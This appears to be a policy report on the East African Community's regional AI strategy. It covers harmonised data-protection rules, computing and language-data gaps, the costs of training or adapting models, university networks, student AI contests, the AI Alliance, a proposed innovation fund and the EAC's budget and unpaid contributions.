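The EAC has worked on common rules for well over a decade. A task force wrote a framework for cyberlaws with help from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and EAC ministers adopted it in 2010. It covered electronic transactions and signatures, computer crime, consumer protection and data protection, though on data protection the task force mostly recommended further work. A second framework covered subjects such as intellectual property, competition and taxation.

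Partner States were slow to legislate on privacy. Kenya and Uganda passed their data protection Acts in 2019, nine years after the EAC's first framework, followed by Rwanda in 2021 and Tanzania in 2022. The EU's data protection regulation influenced all four laws, and probably explains their similarities better than the EAC framework does. The EAC let each parliament choose its own timing and wording, so the four states ended up with four different rules on exporting data.

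Work on a single digital market has also produced uneven results. From 2014, several states capped the price of mobile calls made while roaming in each other's countries, though Tanzania and Burundi did not join at first. The World Bank later drew up a plan for a wider digital market. At a meeting in October 2026, officials were still updating the baseline data for the EAC's e-commerce strategy. The chair, Chris Matsiko of Uganda's trade ministry, listed gaps in regulation, payments and consumer protection, according to the East African Community.

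The East African Community's current work on data began around 2024. That October, it announced a Data Governance Policy Framework to harmonise its member states' rules (East African Community, 2024). National regulators met in Kigali to validate the framework, according to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *East African Community Data Protection Knowledge Exchange & Data Governance Policy Framework*. In December, the Secretariat convened data experts to discuss cross-border flows (East African Community, *EAC readies to accelerate regional digital integration with cross-border data flow framework*, 2024).

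That work led to the Cross-Border Data Flows Framework, which experts validated in Dar es Salaam in mid-2026. They also authorised the Secretariat to move to the next stage of developing legislation, The Citizen reported in July. The 2010 framework did not get this far on data protection.

### Four routes to common rules

#### Mutual recognition

Two states can agree that each protects data well enough for it to move between them without further safeguards. Kenya is close to such a deal with the EU. The two sides started technical talks in 2024 and announced on 16 November 2026 that they had concluded them, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). McGrath and Kassait's *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath* (2026) presented the deal as the first such partnership between the EU and an African country. Both sides still have to adopt formal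 decisions, according to the European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue*.

Kenyan law already allows similar agreements with neighbours. But eight states would need 28 separate agreements to cover every pair, and the talks between Kenya and the EU took two years. South Sudan also has no comprehensive data protection law for the others to recognise.

The EU deal could complicate regional sharing. When the EU assesses a country's rules, it considers whether they let European data travel onward to places with weaker protection. If Kenya let data flow to all its neighbours on easy terms, it might put its access to European data at risk. But the deal could also give neighbours a commercial reason to raise their standards, since Kenyan outsourcing firms would be able to handle European customers' data with less paperwork than Ugandan rivals.

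#### Model clauses

Regulators could instead agree on standard terms for companies to add to their contracts. Kenya's guidance already describes most of what such terms would need, including security measures, audits, compensation, and the return or deletion of data when the contract ends. If regulators in Kampala and Kigali accepted the same text, a clinic would not have to hire a lawyer in each country.

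Contracts are probably the quickest route, because regulators could start before every parliament acts. They could even give some protection to patients in Juba, if the patients were allowed to enforce the terms. But a contract binds only the organisations that sign it, so it cannot stop a government from demanding the data. Compliance would also be hard to check, since a rural clinic is unlikely to send inspectors to a data centre in Kigali. Kenya's consent requirement for health data would still apply, because a contract cannot override a statute.

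#### A regional data framework

The Cross-Border Data Flows Framework could supply the data rules that the Kigali declaration left open. Baker Birikujja, who heads Uganda's data protection office, told The Citizen that it would set minimum standards while each state kept its own laws and institutions. The framework also provides a basis for common certification and shared procedures for data breaches. The experts recommended a pilot with public bodies and companies, including small ones, before wider use.

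A pilot would be a sensible way to test whether the rules work for a clinic as well as for a bank. A drawback of minimum standards is that countries can keep stricter rules of their own. If Kenya kept its consent rule for sensitive data, the company in the example would still have to trace its 200,000 patients.

DR Congo and Burundi may face a second set of rules because they also belong to the Economic Community of Central African States. That bloc held a workshop in Brazzaville on 19 and 20 October 2026 to validate its own data governance framework for its eleven members, according to allAfrica's *Vers un cadre commun de gouvernance des données en Afrique centrale* (2026). If the two frameworks set different conditions, a hospital in Bukavu, DR Congo, could have to satisfy both.

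#### A binding EAC instrument

The states could also put the rules in a binding EAC instrument, such as an Act of the Community. The EAC is developing a unified legal framework for data protection and cybersecurity, according to The Citizen's *Tanzania's data governance progress offers model for East African states*. The Secretariat's instructions from Dar es Salaam are consistent with this, but there is no published Bill or timetable.

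An Act would be the most useful option for the tuberculosis tool. It could replace conflicting conditions on data exports with one test, and specify which regulator leads when a system fails in several countries and how the rules apply to trained models. It could also create rights in South Sudan without a national statute, although patients there would still need an office that could enforce them.

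A regional Act would be the hardest route politically. Kenya would have to decide whether to relax its consent rule, Rwanda whether to give up its storage certificate, and Tanzania how much control it could share. Musoni and colleagues recommend a more gradual approach, in which the EAC helps countries without data laws pass them and pushes for ratification of the Malabo Convention. If the Secretariat drafts an Act anyway, it could start with narrower uses that governments already accept, such as disease surveillance, and leave commercial health data until the regulators have more experience working together.

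## Does the region have the computing power, language data and skills?

East Africa has a growing number of people who can work with AI, but it has little computing power, and most of its languages lack usable text and recordings. The region could afford to adapt existing AI models to its needs. Training a model to rival the leading American and Chinese ones would cost far more, and that model would still run on imported chips.

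AI sovereignty is a demanding aim. The news site iAfrica described it as a plan for AI systems that are trained on East African data, work in languages such as Kiswahili, run on regional equipment and are governed by regional rules. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's ICT minister, said at the Kigali conference that East Africans should also receive the income that AI generates in the region, according to ITWeb Africa's *EAC moves to create unified "AI Sovereignty" bloc*. A country can achieve some of these aims without the others. For example, a Kiswahili assistant in a Nairobi data centre might meet Kenyan data rules but still depend on an American company's model.

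### Computing power, electricity and internet access

Large AI models run in data centres, whose size engineers usually measure by how much electricity they can draw. Africa has about 0.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to estimates from the Kigali conference recorded by Sibomana and colleagues, and demand could reach 1.5 to 2.2 gigawatts by 2030, roughly four to five and a half times the present capacity. Much of the existing capacity presumably serves banks, phone companies and ordinary websites, so 0.4 gigawatts overstates what is available for AI.

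Joachim Schmitt, a German development official, said in August that Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to EAC-Germany's *EAC and Germany Launch 2nd Artificial Intelligence Innovation Challenge* (2026). He also said that four countries had received 80% of the $1.25 billion invested in African AI since 2019, and that East Africa was similarly uneven, with some countries far ahead and others just starting.

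Ministers cannot work out from these continental figures how many AI chips a researcher in Kampala or Juba can use. To plan shared equipment, they would need to know how many suitable chips each state has, who may book them, how often the power fails and what an hour of use costs. The total capacity of a country's data centres is a poor substitute for this information, because ordinary servers may be almost useless for training AI.

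Figures on internet access also need care. William Baraza, who heads a regional telecommunications training institute, told the Kigali conference that 38% to 43% of Africa's 1.58 billion people were connected. That would leave at least 900 million offline, but he said 700 to 800 million. He attributed about 570 million of them to East Africa, far more than the EAC's whole population. He may have meant a much wider region, but the figure is not useful for planning in the EAC.

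Seven undersea cables reach the East African coast, according to Baraza. Steve Kisakye, a partner at the firm Axum, said at another session that some internet capacity was unused while rural areas still had poor connections. This suggests that another cable would help many villages less than cheaper data and better inland links. Burundi, Rwanda, South Sudan and Uganda have no coast, so their connections to those cables also depend on their neighbours.

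Electricity may be one of the region's advantages. Nardos Bekele-Thomas, who heads the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, pointed to the Rift Valley's geothermal energy in remarks a colleague delivered for her. Geothermal plants use underground heat and can run day and night, which suits data centres. A clinic in another country could use a data centre's computers remotely, with only enough local power for a laptop and a connection.

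She also mentioned the copper, graphite and rare earths that AI hardware needs. These materials give the region less control than they might seem to, because no Partner State manufactures advanced AI chips, and supplying copper from DR Congo doesn't give Congolese universities access to servers.

Some work is under way, but the conference record contains few details. Musenero cited new "AI studios" in Uganda and work to modernise the country's datasets. The European Union described investments in supercomputers and "AI factories" intended to support both African and European partners. Neither account specifies how many chips would be available to East African users. Kenya's research network, KENET, already connects universities, and participants in Kigali recommended it as a model for the other states.

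Amine Idriss of AUDA-NEPAD urged governments to become the first large customers of local data centres. A company has to pay for the building, chips and power connection before a data centre earns anything, so a ministry's promise to buy computing for five years could persuade a bank to lend. But if the ministry has little use for AI, taxpayers will pay for computing that it doesn't use.

### Training, adapting or renting a model

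A government that wants an AI system in Kiswahili can train a new model, adapt an existing one or pay to use someone else's, and these options differ greatly in cost.

Training a language model involves processing huge amounts of text and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the text well. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about six calculations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 7 × 10²³ calculations. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, training would take 57 years on one chip or three weeks on 1,000 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, the computing would cost about $1.5 million.

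Training a leading model might take 10²⁶ calculations, which would cost around $200 million on the same assumptions. That covers one successful run but not salaries, data or failed experiments. Finishing in a month would require almost 100,000 chips. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, they would draw about 135 megawatts, or a third of Africa's current data-centre capacity.

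The eight Partner States could raise $200 million once, since it is less than 0.1% of their combined GDP. But they would have to spend as much again when better models appeared, and they would have to compete with some of the world's richest companies for specialists. The money would probably do more good in schools, hospitals or language data.

Adapting a model costs much less. A developer releases an "open" model that anyone can download, and a local team continues training it on text from, say, Kenyan farmers and clinics. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of new text takes about 33 hours of computation on one chip and costs $100. A real project would need several chips to hold the model in memory and many attempts to get good results, so the computing bill might reach thousands of dollars. Most of the budget would go to paying people to collect, correct and label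 the data.

A third option is to pay a company for each use of its model over the internet. A ministry can start within days and get a much stronger system than it could build itself. However, the company can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it, and users' questions may be sent abroad.

| Route | Computing cost in the example | What the region controls | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
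| Train a leading model | About $200 million per successful run | The model, its data and where it runs | The chips |
| Train a small model | About $1.5 million | The same, but with a weaker model | The chips |
| Adapt an open model | From about $100 per run | The local data, the adapted copy and where it runs | The chips and the original model |
| Rent access | A fee for each use | The terms of the contract, at most | The chips, the model and usually the hosting |

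Adapted open models look like the best basis for public services in local languages. A hospital could keep using its copy even if the developer stopped releasing new versions. For harder tasks that involve no sensitive data, governments could rent stronger models. Governments would still need chips to run an adapted model for many people, and this cost grows with each user, whereas training is a one-off expense.

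Many useful systems are also much smaller than any of these. Solimo Rajab and Adam Ali of the Islamic University in Uganda combined several simple models to predict severe malaria, using the records of 2,206 patients. The combined model was 83% accurate and took a third of a second to make each prediction. Their work needed a suitable dataset far more than a large data centre. The records came from a public dataset, so a hospital should still test the system on its own patients.

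A project on malaria deaths among children in DR Congo had a more serious weakness. Aymar Akilimali and colleagues compared two forecasting methods using monthly deaths in each province from 2020 to 2023. The better one was off by about six deaths on average, but that error was for the same data they had used to train it. A model can fit past deaths closely and still forecast badly, so health officials would need to compare its 2024 forecasts with actual deaths before relying on it to distribute medicine.

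### Why some languages are harder for AI

Language models are trained on far more English than Luganda or Somali. When a language has little training text, many of its words appear only a few times, and the model misses local expressions, place names and facts. The available text may come mainly from news sites, government documents and religious books, which are of limited help in understanding how a patient describes a stomach ache.

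Kiswahili grammar adds to the problem because one verb has a very large number of forms, and some may never appear in a model's training data. For example, the single word "hatutawaambia" means "we will not tell them" and includes the subject, tense, negation and object. Models also tend to split words in less common languages into more tokens than English words. Companies usually charge by the token, so a Luganda speaker may pay more for the same answer.

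Models can partly make up for a shortage of data in one language by using what they learned from others. A model that learned the symptoms of malaria from English texts may be able to explain them in Kiswahili, even if it was trained on few Kiswahili medical texts. This works better between closely related languages. Kinyarwanda and Kirundi speakers can largely understand one another, so Rwanda and Burundi could both gain from a shared collection of recordings.

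Audace Niyonkuru of Digital Umuganda also said in Kigali that many African languages have stronger oral than written traditions, and that some lack a standard spelling. People therefore have to record speakers, write down what they say and agree on how to spell it, because collecting more websites would not solve the problem. This could take a lot of work in South Sudan, whose information minister told the conference that the country has more than 60 communities and many languages, as well as Kiswahili and several forms of Arabic.

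Niyonkuru's company sells an alternative to the AI assistants he finds poorly suited to Africa, so he has a commercial interest in that view, but he also knows the problem firsthand. The summary of his speech contains no test results. Models have improved quickly since March 2026, and the gap may already be smaller in Kiswahili than in languages with less text.

A fair test would ask the same questions in different languages. Ugandan nurses could write 500 questions that patients often ask, in both Luganda and English, and doctors could mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A model that was right 95% of the time in English and 80% in Luganda would be wrong four times as often in Luganda. The nurses should write the Luganda questions themselves, because translated questions often keep the wording and assumptions of the original. They should also keep some questions private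 so that developers cannot train a model on the answers.

In a project from the Kigali conference, Japhari Muna Mbaru and colleagues in Tanzania adapted CLIP, a model that links images with text, to recognise sign language. In each round they gave the system one example of each of five signs, then had it identify which of the five appeared in a new clip. It was right 97.63% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is an impressive result from very little data, but the score can easily mislead. A deaf patient talking to a doctor uses far more than five signs, joins them into sentences and may sign quickly or in poor light, so a clinic would need a much harder test before relying on the system.

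### Kinyarwanda data and the Kiswahili benchmarks

Digital Umuganda has built one of the region's better-known language datasets, for Kinyarwanda. Panellists in Kigali, including Niyonkuru himself, discussed several of its limits. The data lacks consistent standards, which makes it hard to combine with other collections. For example, if two volunteers spell the same spoken word differently, a speech program may treat it as two words or mark a correct answer as wrong.

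The dataset also does not cover the full range of dialects and usage. A program trained mainly on recordings of young people in Kigali might misunderstand an older farmer from another province. More recordings would help only if the project chose speakers to fill such gaps. The panellists also said that Rwanda lacked dedicated laboratories for checking the accuracy of the resulting models. That seems cheaper to fix than the shortage of data centres, because a testing laboratory mostly needs linguists, a modest computer and a good set of test questions.

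The panel on languages favoured combining Kiswahili with support for local languages in regional work. Kiswahili is an obvious starting point because people in several Partner States already use it across borders. But if the EAC spent nearly everything on Kiswahili, it could leave out many people in Burundi, Somalia and South Sudan, as well as rural Ugandans who mainly speak other languages.

In October, ministers ordered Kiswahili certification benchmarks, but The Observer's brief account does not make clear what they would certify. The benchmarks could test AI systems, so that a ministry would know whether an assistant's Kiswahili was good enough before buying it, or they could set standards for people who earn AI certificates through courses taught in Kiswahili. Either would be useful, but they would need different experts and tests.

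If the ministers meant to certify AI systems, a single pass mark would be a mistake, because errors that are acceptable in an assistant that helps tourists order food would be unacceptable in a program that explains how much medicine to give a child. The benchmarks would also have to cover speech, since many users will prefer talking to typing, and include the Kiswahili of eastern DR Congo, which differs from the standard form taught in Tanzania. Someone would have to repeat the tests whenever a company changed its model, which may happen several times a year.

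The East African Kiswahili Commission, an EAC institution, would be a natural choice to help write the language questions. Its executive secretary, Caroline Asiimwe, was on the Kigali language panel. The commission would still need doctors for the health questions and engineers to run the tests.

### The university network

The Regional AI Network of universities, which launched in Nairobi on 29 July 2026, may be the strongest part of the region's effort. Each country has a lead university, or "node", and the nodes will share courses, research projects and staff. More than 140 institutions applied, according to Kabale University (2026), which won the Ugandan place jointly with Bishop Stuart University and Uganda's research and education network. The ministers approved the network in October 2026.

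The other nodes so far are the University of Burundi, Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Kenya, the University of Rwanda, SIMAD University in Somalia and the University of Dodoma in Tanzania. The University of Rwanda (2026) describes itself as one of eight nodes, but South Sudan and DR Congo still had none at the launch. Until DR Congo has a node, about a third of the EAC's people will live in a country without a lead university in the network.

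The universities start from very different positions. The University of Rwanda works with two other local institutions and Carnegie Mellon University, an American university with a campus in Kigali. The University of Burundi might gain more from the network than the University of Rwanda does, but only if it has the staff and equipment to take part. A university gains little from a joint research project if it only supplies the data while its partner designs the model.

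The selection includes universities in Dodoma, Kabale and Nyeri (the home of Dedan Kimathi University), which are some distance from their countries' main commercial centres. This could open AI careers to students who cannot afford to live in Nairobi or Kampala, though small-town universities may find it harder to attract experienced researchers.

IUCEA intends the network to become the basis for a regional AI centre of excellence. The centre would help universities align their AI curricula (IUCEA, 2026). The Kigali declaration also calls for a centre of excellence, but for emerging technologies in general and with a role in policy and infrastructure. It is unclear whether these are the same institution. If they are separate, they could compete for the same few experts.

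At the Kigali conference, Houssein Ahmed Assowe of the University of Djibouti spoke about AI research in the Horn of Africa, including work on language processing in Somalia and Djibouti. He said the main difficulties were infrastructure, funding and keeping skilled people, and recommended better basic teaching in science and mathematics. Universities in a network can share specialists fairly quickly, but this cannot make up for students arriving without the mathematics they need to follow the course.

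### The AI module and teacher training

The foundational AI module that ministers approved in October is for undergraduates in every subject. IUCEA invited experts from universities, companies, government and civil society to review a draft on 16 July 2026, in a session scheduled for just over four hours, according to its *Stakeholder engagement session for AI Foundation Module* (2026).

One introductory module could teach a law student to check whether an AI assistant has invented a court case, or a nursing student not to paste a patient's notes into a public chatbot. Engineers who adapt models or maintain data centres need years of mathematics, programming and practice, which one module can't provide. But if most universities teach it, the module could have a larger effect than specialist degrees, because a country has many more future nurses, teachers and civil servants than AI engineers.

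Lecturers will also need training, as many have had no formal teaching in AI. The three teacher-education documents that ministers endorsed address this problem only for those who train schoolteachers. The draft of the first sets out the AI skills teachers need, at several levels. The second, a policy for teacher-training institutions, sorts uses of AI by risk and calls for human supervision where the consequences are serious. The third is a code of conduct for lecturers, student teachers and administrators, and covers uses such as marking students' work.

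Suppose a lecturer uses AI to mark essays, and the program gives low marks to trainees who write in a second language. The first document should help the lecturer recognise the problem, the policy should require a person to check important results, and the code should make the lecturer responsible for those results. But all three depend on colleges having time to train staff and deal with complaints, and a college with 80 trainees per lecturer may adopt the documents and still mark essays by machine.

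Foreign organisations already provide some of the teaching. Quenum (2025) reported in *IUCEA and MindHYVE.ai Launch Two-Year Programme to Build Regional AI Skills* that IUCEA signed an agreement with MindHYVE.ai in December 2025 to give more than 170 universities AI learning tools and 50 certified courses. The two organisations planned to offer certificates jointly with the California Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Students could benefit sooner than if every university wrote its own course, but when the two-year programme ends, the universities may have to pay to keep or replace tools that their staff have built their teaching around.

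Another programme trains lecturers at 30 universities to teach a local version of a Google DeepMind curriculum. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funds it in Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, according to AIMS's *AI Research Foundations for Higher Education*. Kenya is the only EAC member among them, so the programme could widen Kenya's lead over its neighbours. One advantage over buying finished courses is that the lecturers learn to teach the material themselves and can keep changing it after the funding ends in 2028.

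### The AI4EAC student contests

The region's best-known AI training effort is AI4EAC, a student contest whose first edition ended in March 2026. The students took six months of courses and practical training, then built models on real data for problems in finance, health, farming and careers. Zindi, an African platform for data-science contests, ran the contest with IUCEA, EASTECO and other partners.

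The conference proceedings list 110 universities, 3,852 registered participants, 986 people in the final weekend and 5,126 submissions for the AI4EAC contest. EAC-Germany gives 3,891 participants but only 57 universities. The higher university count may include every institution that a student named when registering, and the lower one only those that took a fuller part. The proceedings also print the same four figures for a separate contest for women and young entrepreneurs, which is almost certainly a mistake. The journalist Murigi attributed the 110 universities and more than 3,800 students to AI4EAC.

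About a quarter of those who registered reached the final weekend, which is a normal drop for free online courses and contests. In one practice round, 132 people joined and 54 were active, according to Zindi's *AI4EAC Health Practice Challenge* (2026). Registration mainly shows interest, so the 986 finalists are a better measure of serious participation, though some may have known how to build models before they signed up.

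Students from Carnegie Mellon's African campus, in Rwanda, took five of the twelve top-three places in the four final contests. Students from universities in Kenya took another five, and a Congolese and a Tanzanian university took one each. Since Carnegie Mellon recruits talented students from many countries, its success is better evidence of its selection and teaching than of the quality of Rwandan education as a whole. The organisers also gave prizes to the best entrant or team from each of seven countries, but the published list has no winner from South Sudan.

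Contests like these test a real but narrow skill. The organisers supply a cleaned dataset and a clear question, and the entrant whose predictions have the smallest error wins. A student can do well without ever having found the data, decided whether AI is useful at all or persuaded a clinic or a bank to use the result, though these tasks may take up much of an engineer's time at work.

The counts also do not show how many participants found a job. Top performers could get internships, but the organisers' public figures do not include how many did or whether employers kept them on. The organisers could usefully test students before and after the course, then ask a year later whether they use AI at work, what they earn and which country they live in. They should also follow some similar students who did not take part. Otherwise they might credit the course with jobs that ambitious students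 would have found anyway.

The second edition began in August 2026 and aims to reach 20,000 people through AI training, five times as many as registered for the first. It offers $50,000 in prizes and a new contest on detecting and responding to Ebola outbreaks. The target should not be hard to meet if "reach" includes everyone who opens an online lesson. If a quarter of the 20,000 stayed until the final weekend, as in the first edition, the organisers would have about 5,000 serious participants, a large group for a region with few AI specialists.

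The greater difficulty may be giving skilled people reasons to stay. Participants in Kigali said that they were leaving because they found too few opportunities at home, and that procurement rules made it hard for local firms to sell to governments. Tanzania selects talented students early, trains them intensively and helps them study at leading universities abroad. This could produce excellent researchers, but studying there also introduces them to employers who pay far more. Those who leave may still help by sending money, starting companies or working with former colleagues, so it would be a mistake to require every student to return immediately. Well-equipped laboratories and government contracts for local firms would give them better reasons to come back.

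### What the states gain and lose by sharing

Sharing equipment could save a lot of money. Suppose each of the eight states buys 100 AI chips and uses them a third of the time. The region would own 800 chips to do the work of about 267. A shared centre with 400 chips could do the same work by using them two thirds of the time, and a researcher with an urgent project could use many more than 100 at once. The centre would also need only one team of specialist engineers, who are hard to find and expensive to keep.

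The Digital Leaders Forum's preferred hybrid model would reduce these savings. Choosing a university in each country avoided a fight over location, and it works reasonably well for teaching. But splitting 400 chips into eight groups of 50 would lose much of the benefit, because training a large model requires fast connections between chips in the same building. Governments could put the main centre in one country, the language-testing laboratory in another and the teacher-training programme in a third, but the main centre would still bring more construction, power investment and skilled jobs than the laboratory or the training programme.

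A host would also gain power over its neighbours. During a dispute, it could delay their access or give its own universities priority. The states could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on how many hours each would get, publishing a record of use and keeping copies of important data and models elsewhere. They could also reserve some hours for users in Burundi, Somalia and South Sudan. Without such a rule, the best-prepared teams would win most of the hours in open competition, and the contest results suggest many of those teams would be in Kenya and Rwanda.

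Even a fair arrangement for sharing a computing centre would leave the region dependent on foreign chips. A shared centre might get a better price by buying hundreds at once, but a supplier's government could restrict exports, and the chips would need replacing after some years. Separate national centres would face the same problems with less bargaining power.

Control over local data and over AI systems in public services is much more achievable for the EAC than full AI sovereignty, from the chips to the finished service, which is not realistic by 2031. A ministry could require that its records remain available in a common format, that it can test a system in Kiswahili before paying, and that an adapted model will keep running if the supplier leaves. It could start with its next contract, even if it rents the computers abroad.

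## Who would carry the strategy out, and who would pay?

EASTECO would lead the work, but national ministries would have to do most of it, and it is not publicly known who would pay. The largest confirmed sum for AI at the regional level is a German commitment of €5 million to the EAC AI Alliance, which mainly supports universities. The EAC itself is short of money. Several members are behind with their contributions, and in September 2025 the EAC ended the contracts of more than 40 staff because it could not pay their salaries.

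### The division of work

There is no public roadmap that assigns tasks, so the table draws on each body's mandate and its work so far.

| Body | Likely work | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Take proposals to ministers, look for money, prepare regional rules on data | Needs consensus among eight governments |
| EASTECO | Lead the strategy, co-ordinate research, report on progress | Has a small budget that covers all of science and technology |
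| IUCEA | Develop common courses and certificates, run the university network | Relies on universities and national regulators to use them |
| National ministries | Pass laws, buy systems, share data, pay for equipment | Answer to their own cabinets and parliaments |
| EAC AI Alliance | Bring partners together, organise training, support policy work | Relies on German money |

If the EAC wanted a common certificate for AI technicians, IUCEA could write the standard, the Alliance could pay for a trial, and the Secretariat could present the result to ministers. But only Burundi's government could decide that the certificate qualifies someone for a technical job in a Burundian ministry. If it did nothing, the other bodies could do little more than remind it.

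EASTECO, the Digital Leaders Forum and the planned centre of excellence all have a part in co-ordinating the strategy, and EAC Germany also describes the Alliance as the platform guiding its "operationalisation". An official in Juba who needed help with a national AI policy could reasonably write to any of the four. Ministers could fix this at little cost by making EASTECO the single point of contact and asking each government to name one official to deal with it.

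### The EAC AI Alliance

The Alliance is mainly a development project. Germany's development ministry (BMZ) commissioned it, and GIZ runs it with EASTECO and IUCEA, according to EAC-Germany. GIZ's *East African Digital Skills, AI Research and Innovation Alliance*, which uses a longer name for the project, gives the two EAC institutions the task of co-ordinating it. iAfrica calls it an IUCEA initiative. These descriptions are compatible, but they do not show who would have the final say if GIZ and the two institutions disagreed.

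The Alliance grew out of dSkills@EA, a three-year digital skills project that IUCEA and GIZ also ran. The project trained more than 4,000 young people and worked with 100 universities and over 300 companies and other private partners, according to EAC Germany's *The East African Community Takes a Defining Step* (2026). The Alliance therefore started with contacts and experience that a new organisation would have needed years to build.

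Its first project was the regional network of universities. The organisers invited bids at the Kigali launch on 30 March 2026, closed bidding on 15 May and launched the network at the end of July. That is fast for an EAC project involving so many institutions.

On 11 August, partners met at the EAC's headquarters in Arusha to discuss AI and launch the second AI4EAC student contest. Equity Group and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a German university, joined the Alliance as partners. Bayer and Cassava Technologies, a pan-African technology company, also attended. At a later education conference, EASTECO and IUCEA joined Microsoft and Equity's foundation on a panel on regional standards and quality checks for AI training, according to EAC Germany's *From AI Ambition to Implementation*.

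Companies can contribute teachers, internships and problems from real workplaces. But Microsoft sells AI products, and Equity is a bank that would have to follow any rules on automated lending. Companies like these should be able to comment on standards but not decide them. The Alliance could make their influence easier to check by publishing its members, their contributions and any role they have in policy work.

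The Alliance's progress so far has mostly been in areas that need little from governments, such as courses, contests and partnerships. GIZ wants the project to bring more practical degree programmes, applied research, and closer links between universities, business and policymakers. The project also includes help with AI policy, but its description does not provide for data centres or a regional regulator. The Alliance could carry out much of the strategy's work on skills, but the other parts would need money and authority from elsewhere.

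### One centre of excellence or two?

The declaration would have the Regional Centre of Excellence for Emerging Technologies cover AI policy, research, innovation, infrastructure and skills across all eight countries. No host, budget or opening date is public. The centre does not seem to exist yet, but the ministers resolved to "establish and strengthen" it, which may mean that they planned to build on an existing project.

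The obvious candidate to carry out the strategy is IUCEA's East African Centre of Excellence in AI Education and Research. The University of Rwanda reported that IUCEA's executive committee approved the centre and that the education and science ministers' Sectoral Council endorsed it at its 20th meeting. Because the centre will build on the new university network, it would probably start as a group of co-operating universities, without a large new building.

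IUCEA's centre is further along, but its remit is narrower. Universities can train specialists, study the effects of AI and advise governments. They are less suited to settling a disagreement between two ICT ministries, or to owning shared computing equipment that hospitals and tax offices use every day. The owner would have to sign the electricity contract, insure the machines and take responsibility if patient records leaked.

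A second centre could take on those jobs, but it would need its own director, staff and host country. The EAC would probably do better to build one centre for research and training, leave policy with EASTECO and the Secretariat, and wait until there is money for shared computing before deciding who should run it.

### The Regional AI Technologies Fund

Shaukat Abdulrazak, who heads Kenya's state department for science, proposed an AI innovation fund on the first day of the Kigali conference. The declaration two days later included one. The fund is to use blended finance, which relies on public or donor money to attract private investors.

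Suppose a fund raises $20 million, with $5 million from governments and donors and $15 million from private investors. The public money takes the first losses. The fund then puts $1 million into each of 20 AI companies.

| Result | Total loss | Loss of public money | Loss of private money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 companies fail, 16 repay what they received | $4 million | $4 million | None |
| 8 companies fail, 12 repay what they received | $8 million | $5 million | $3 million |

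In the second case, private investors lose 20% of their money. Without the public money, they would have lost 40%. The arrangement appeals to governments because $5 million of public money helps put $20 million into local companies.

The drawback is that taxpayers or donors can lose all the money they put in while private investors lose little or nothing. If the investors would have backed the same companies anyway, the public money has only protected them from losses. A well-run fund would therefore look for companies that have a realistic chance of success but cannot get ordinary finance. It would also settle in advance how to divide any profits, so that the public gets a fair share.

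Such a fund could fill a gap. Sibomana and colleagues recorded that Steve Kisakye of Axum said in Kigali that young AI companies lacked "patient capital", money from investors willing to wait years for a return. He also blamed their difficulties on poor access to markets and government contracts. A fund would help less with those problems, because a company with no customers will eventually run out of money and close.

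The fund still has no publicly known size, contributor or manager. The East African Development Bank in Kampala could manage it, since it already lends in several Partner States, but there is no sign that ministers have asked it to.

The states might also struggle to raise their share. If the eight governments split the $5 million in the example equally, each would owe $625,000, which even the poorer ones could afford. But if only the three that regularly pay their EAC contributions paid, the fund would get less than $1.9 million.

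Presenters at the Digital Leaders Forum argued that regional projects are more attractive to investors than isolated national ones if they have aligned regulation, strong institutions and clear owners. Shared computing in the EAC does not yet meet these conditions. The fund could start with companies that sell software across borders and leave larger infrastructure until the states have agreed on common data rules and on who would own the infrastructure.

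### The EAC's budget

In May 2026 the Council of Ministers approved a budget of $110.86 million for the financial year from July 2026 to June 2027 and sent it to the East African Legislative Assembly (EALA). According to EALA (2026), the proposal gave $59.7 million to the Secretariat, $19.2 million to the Assembly, $9.3 million to IUCEA and $2.7 million to EASTECO. EASTECO would receive about 2.4% of the total, or less than one US cent for each person in the region.

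EASTECO's budget has to cover much more than AI, including space science, biotechnology and innovation in small informal businesses. Hiring five AI specialists at $80,000 a year each, including all employment costs, would take up about 15% of it. That team could collect baseline figures and help governments with policy, but would have little money for anything else.

National governments have far more to spend than EASTECO. Uganda's government plans to provide three quarters of the money for its new five-year data strategy. Its share is very roughly $68 million a year, or 25 times EASTECO's whole budget. Small changes in how ministries spend their money could matter more than a large increase in EASTECO's budget.

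The Council approved the 2026/27 budget in the same month that experts validated the strategy, about five months before the education and science ministers adopted it. The budget may contain some money for AI, but it could hardly have been based on a final list of tasks. The first full budget that could be based on one would start in July 2027, a year and a half into the strategy.

A supplementary budget could provide money earlier, but EAC law limits it to 5% of the annual budget, which this year would be about $5.5 million for the whole Community. On 23 June 2026, the Assembly passed a supplementary budget for the financial year ending a week later. It gave EASTECO $644,428 for innovation, digital skills, and women and young entrepreneurs (EALA, 2026). The Assembly's budget committee complained that some requests covered work that had already happened, and doubted that there was time to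 finish the rest.

### Members who do not pay

The EAC may not receive all the money in an approved budget. In June 2026, about $80 million of the original $109 million budget for 2025/26 remained unpaid, according to Africa Confidential's *The region's Ebola response runs into a funding wall* (2026). The unpaid amount probably includes late donor money or older debts, because the Partner States' share of the following year's budget is only $62.8 million.

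Under the old system, every member state owed the East African Community the same amount, although Kenya's economy is many times the size of Burundi's. Only Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania paid regularly. Under a new formula that took effect on 1 July 2026, the states split half the total equally and divide the other half based on each country's economy (Said 2026, *Tanzania clears EAC contributions*).

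If the formula covered the full $62.8 million, each state would owe at least $3.9 million, compared with $7.8 million under equal shares. The poorest members' bills would therefore fall by just under half at most. Africa Confidential puts Kenya's increase at 67%, which would take its bill to about $13 million.

Said reports that the second half depends on GDP, while Africa Confidential says it depends on GDP per person. DR Congo has a fairly large economy but a very large and poor population, so it would pay much more if the measure were total GDP.

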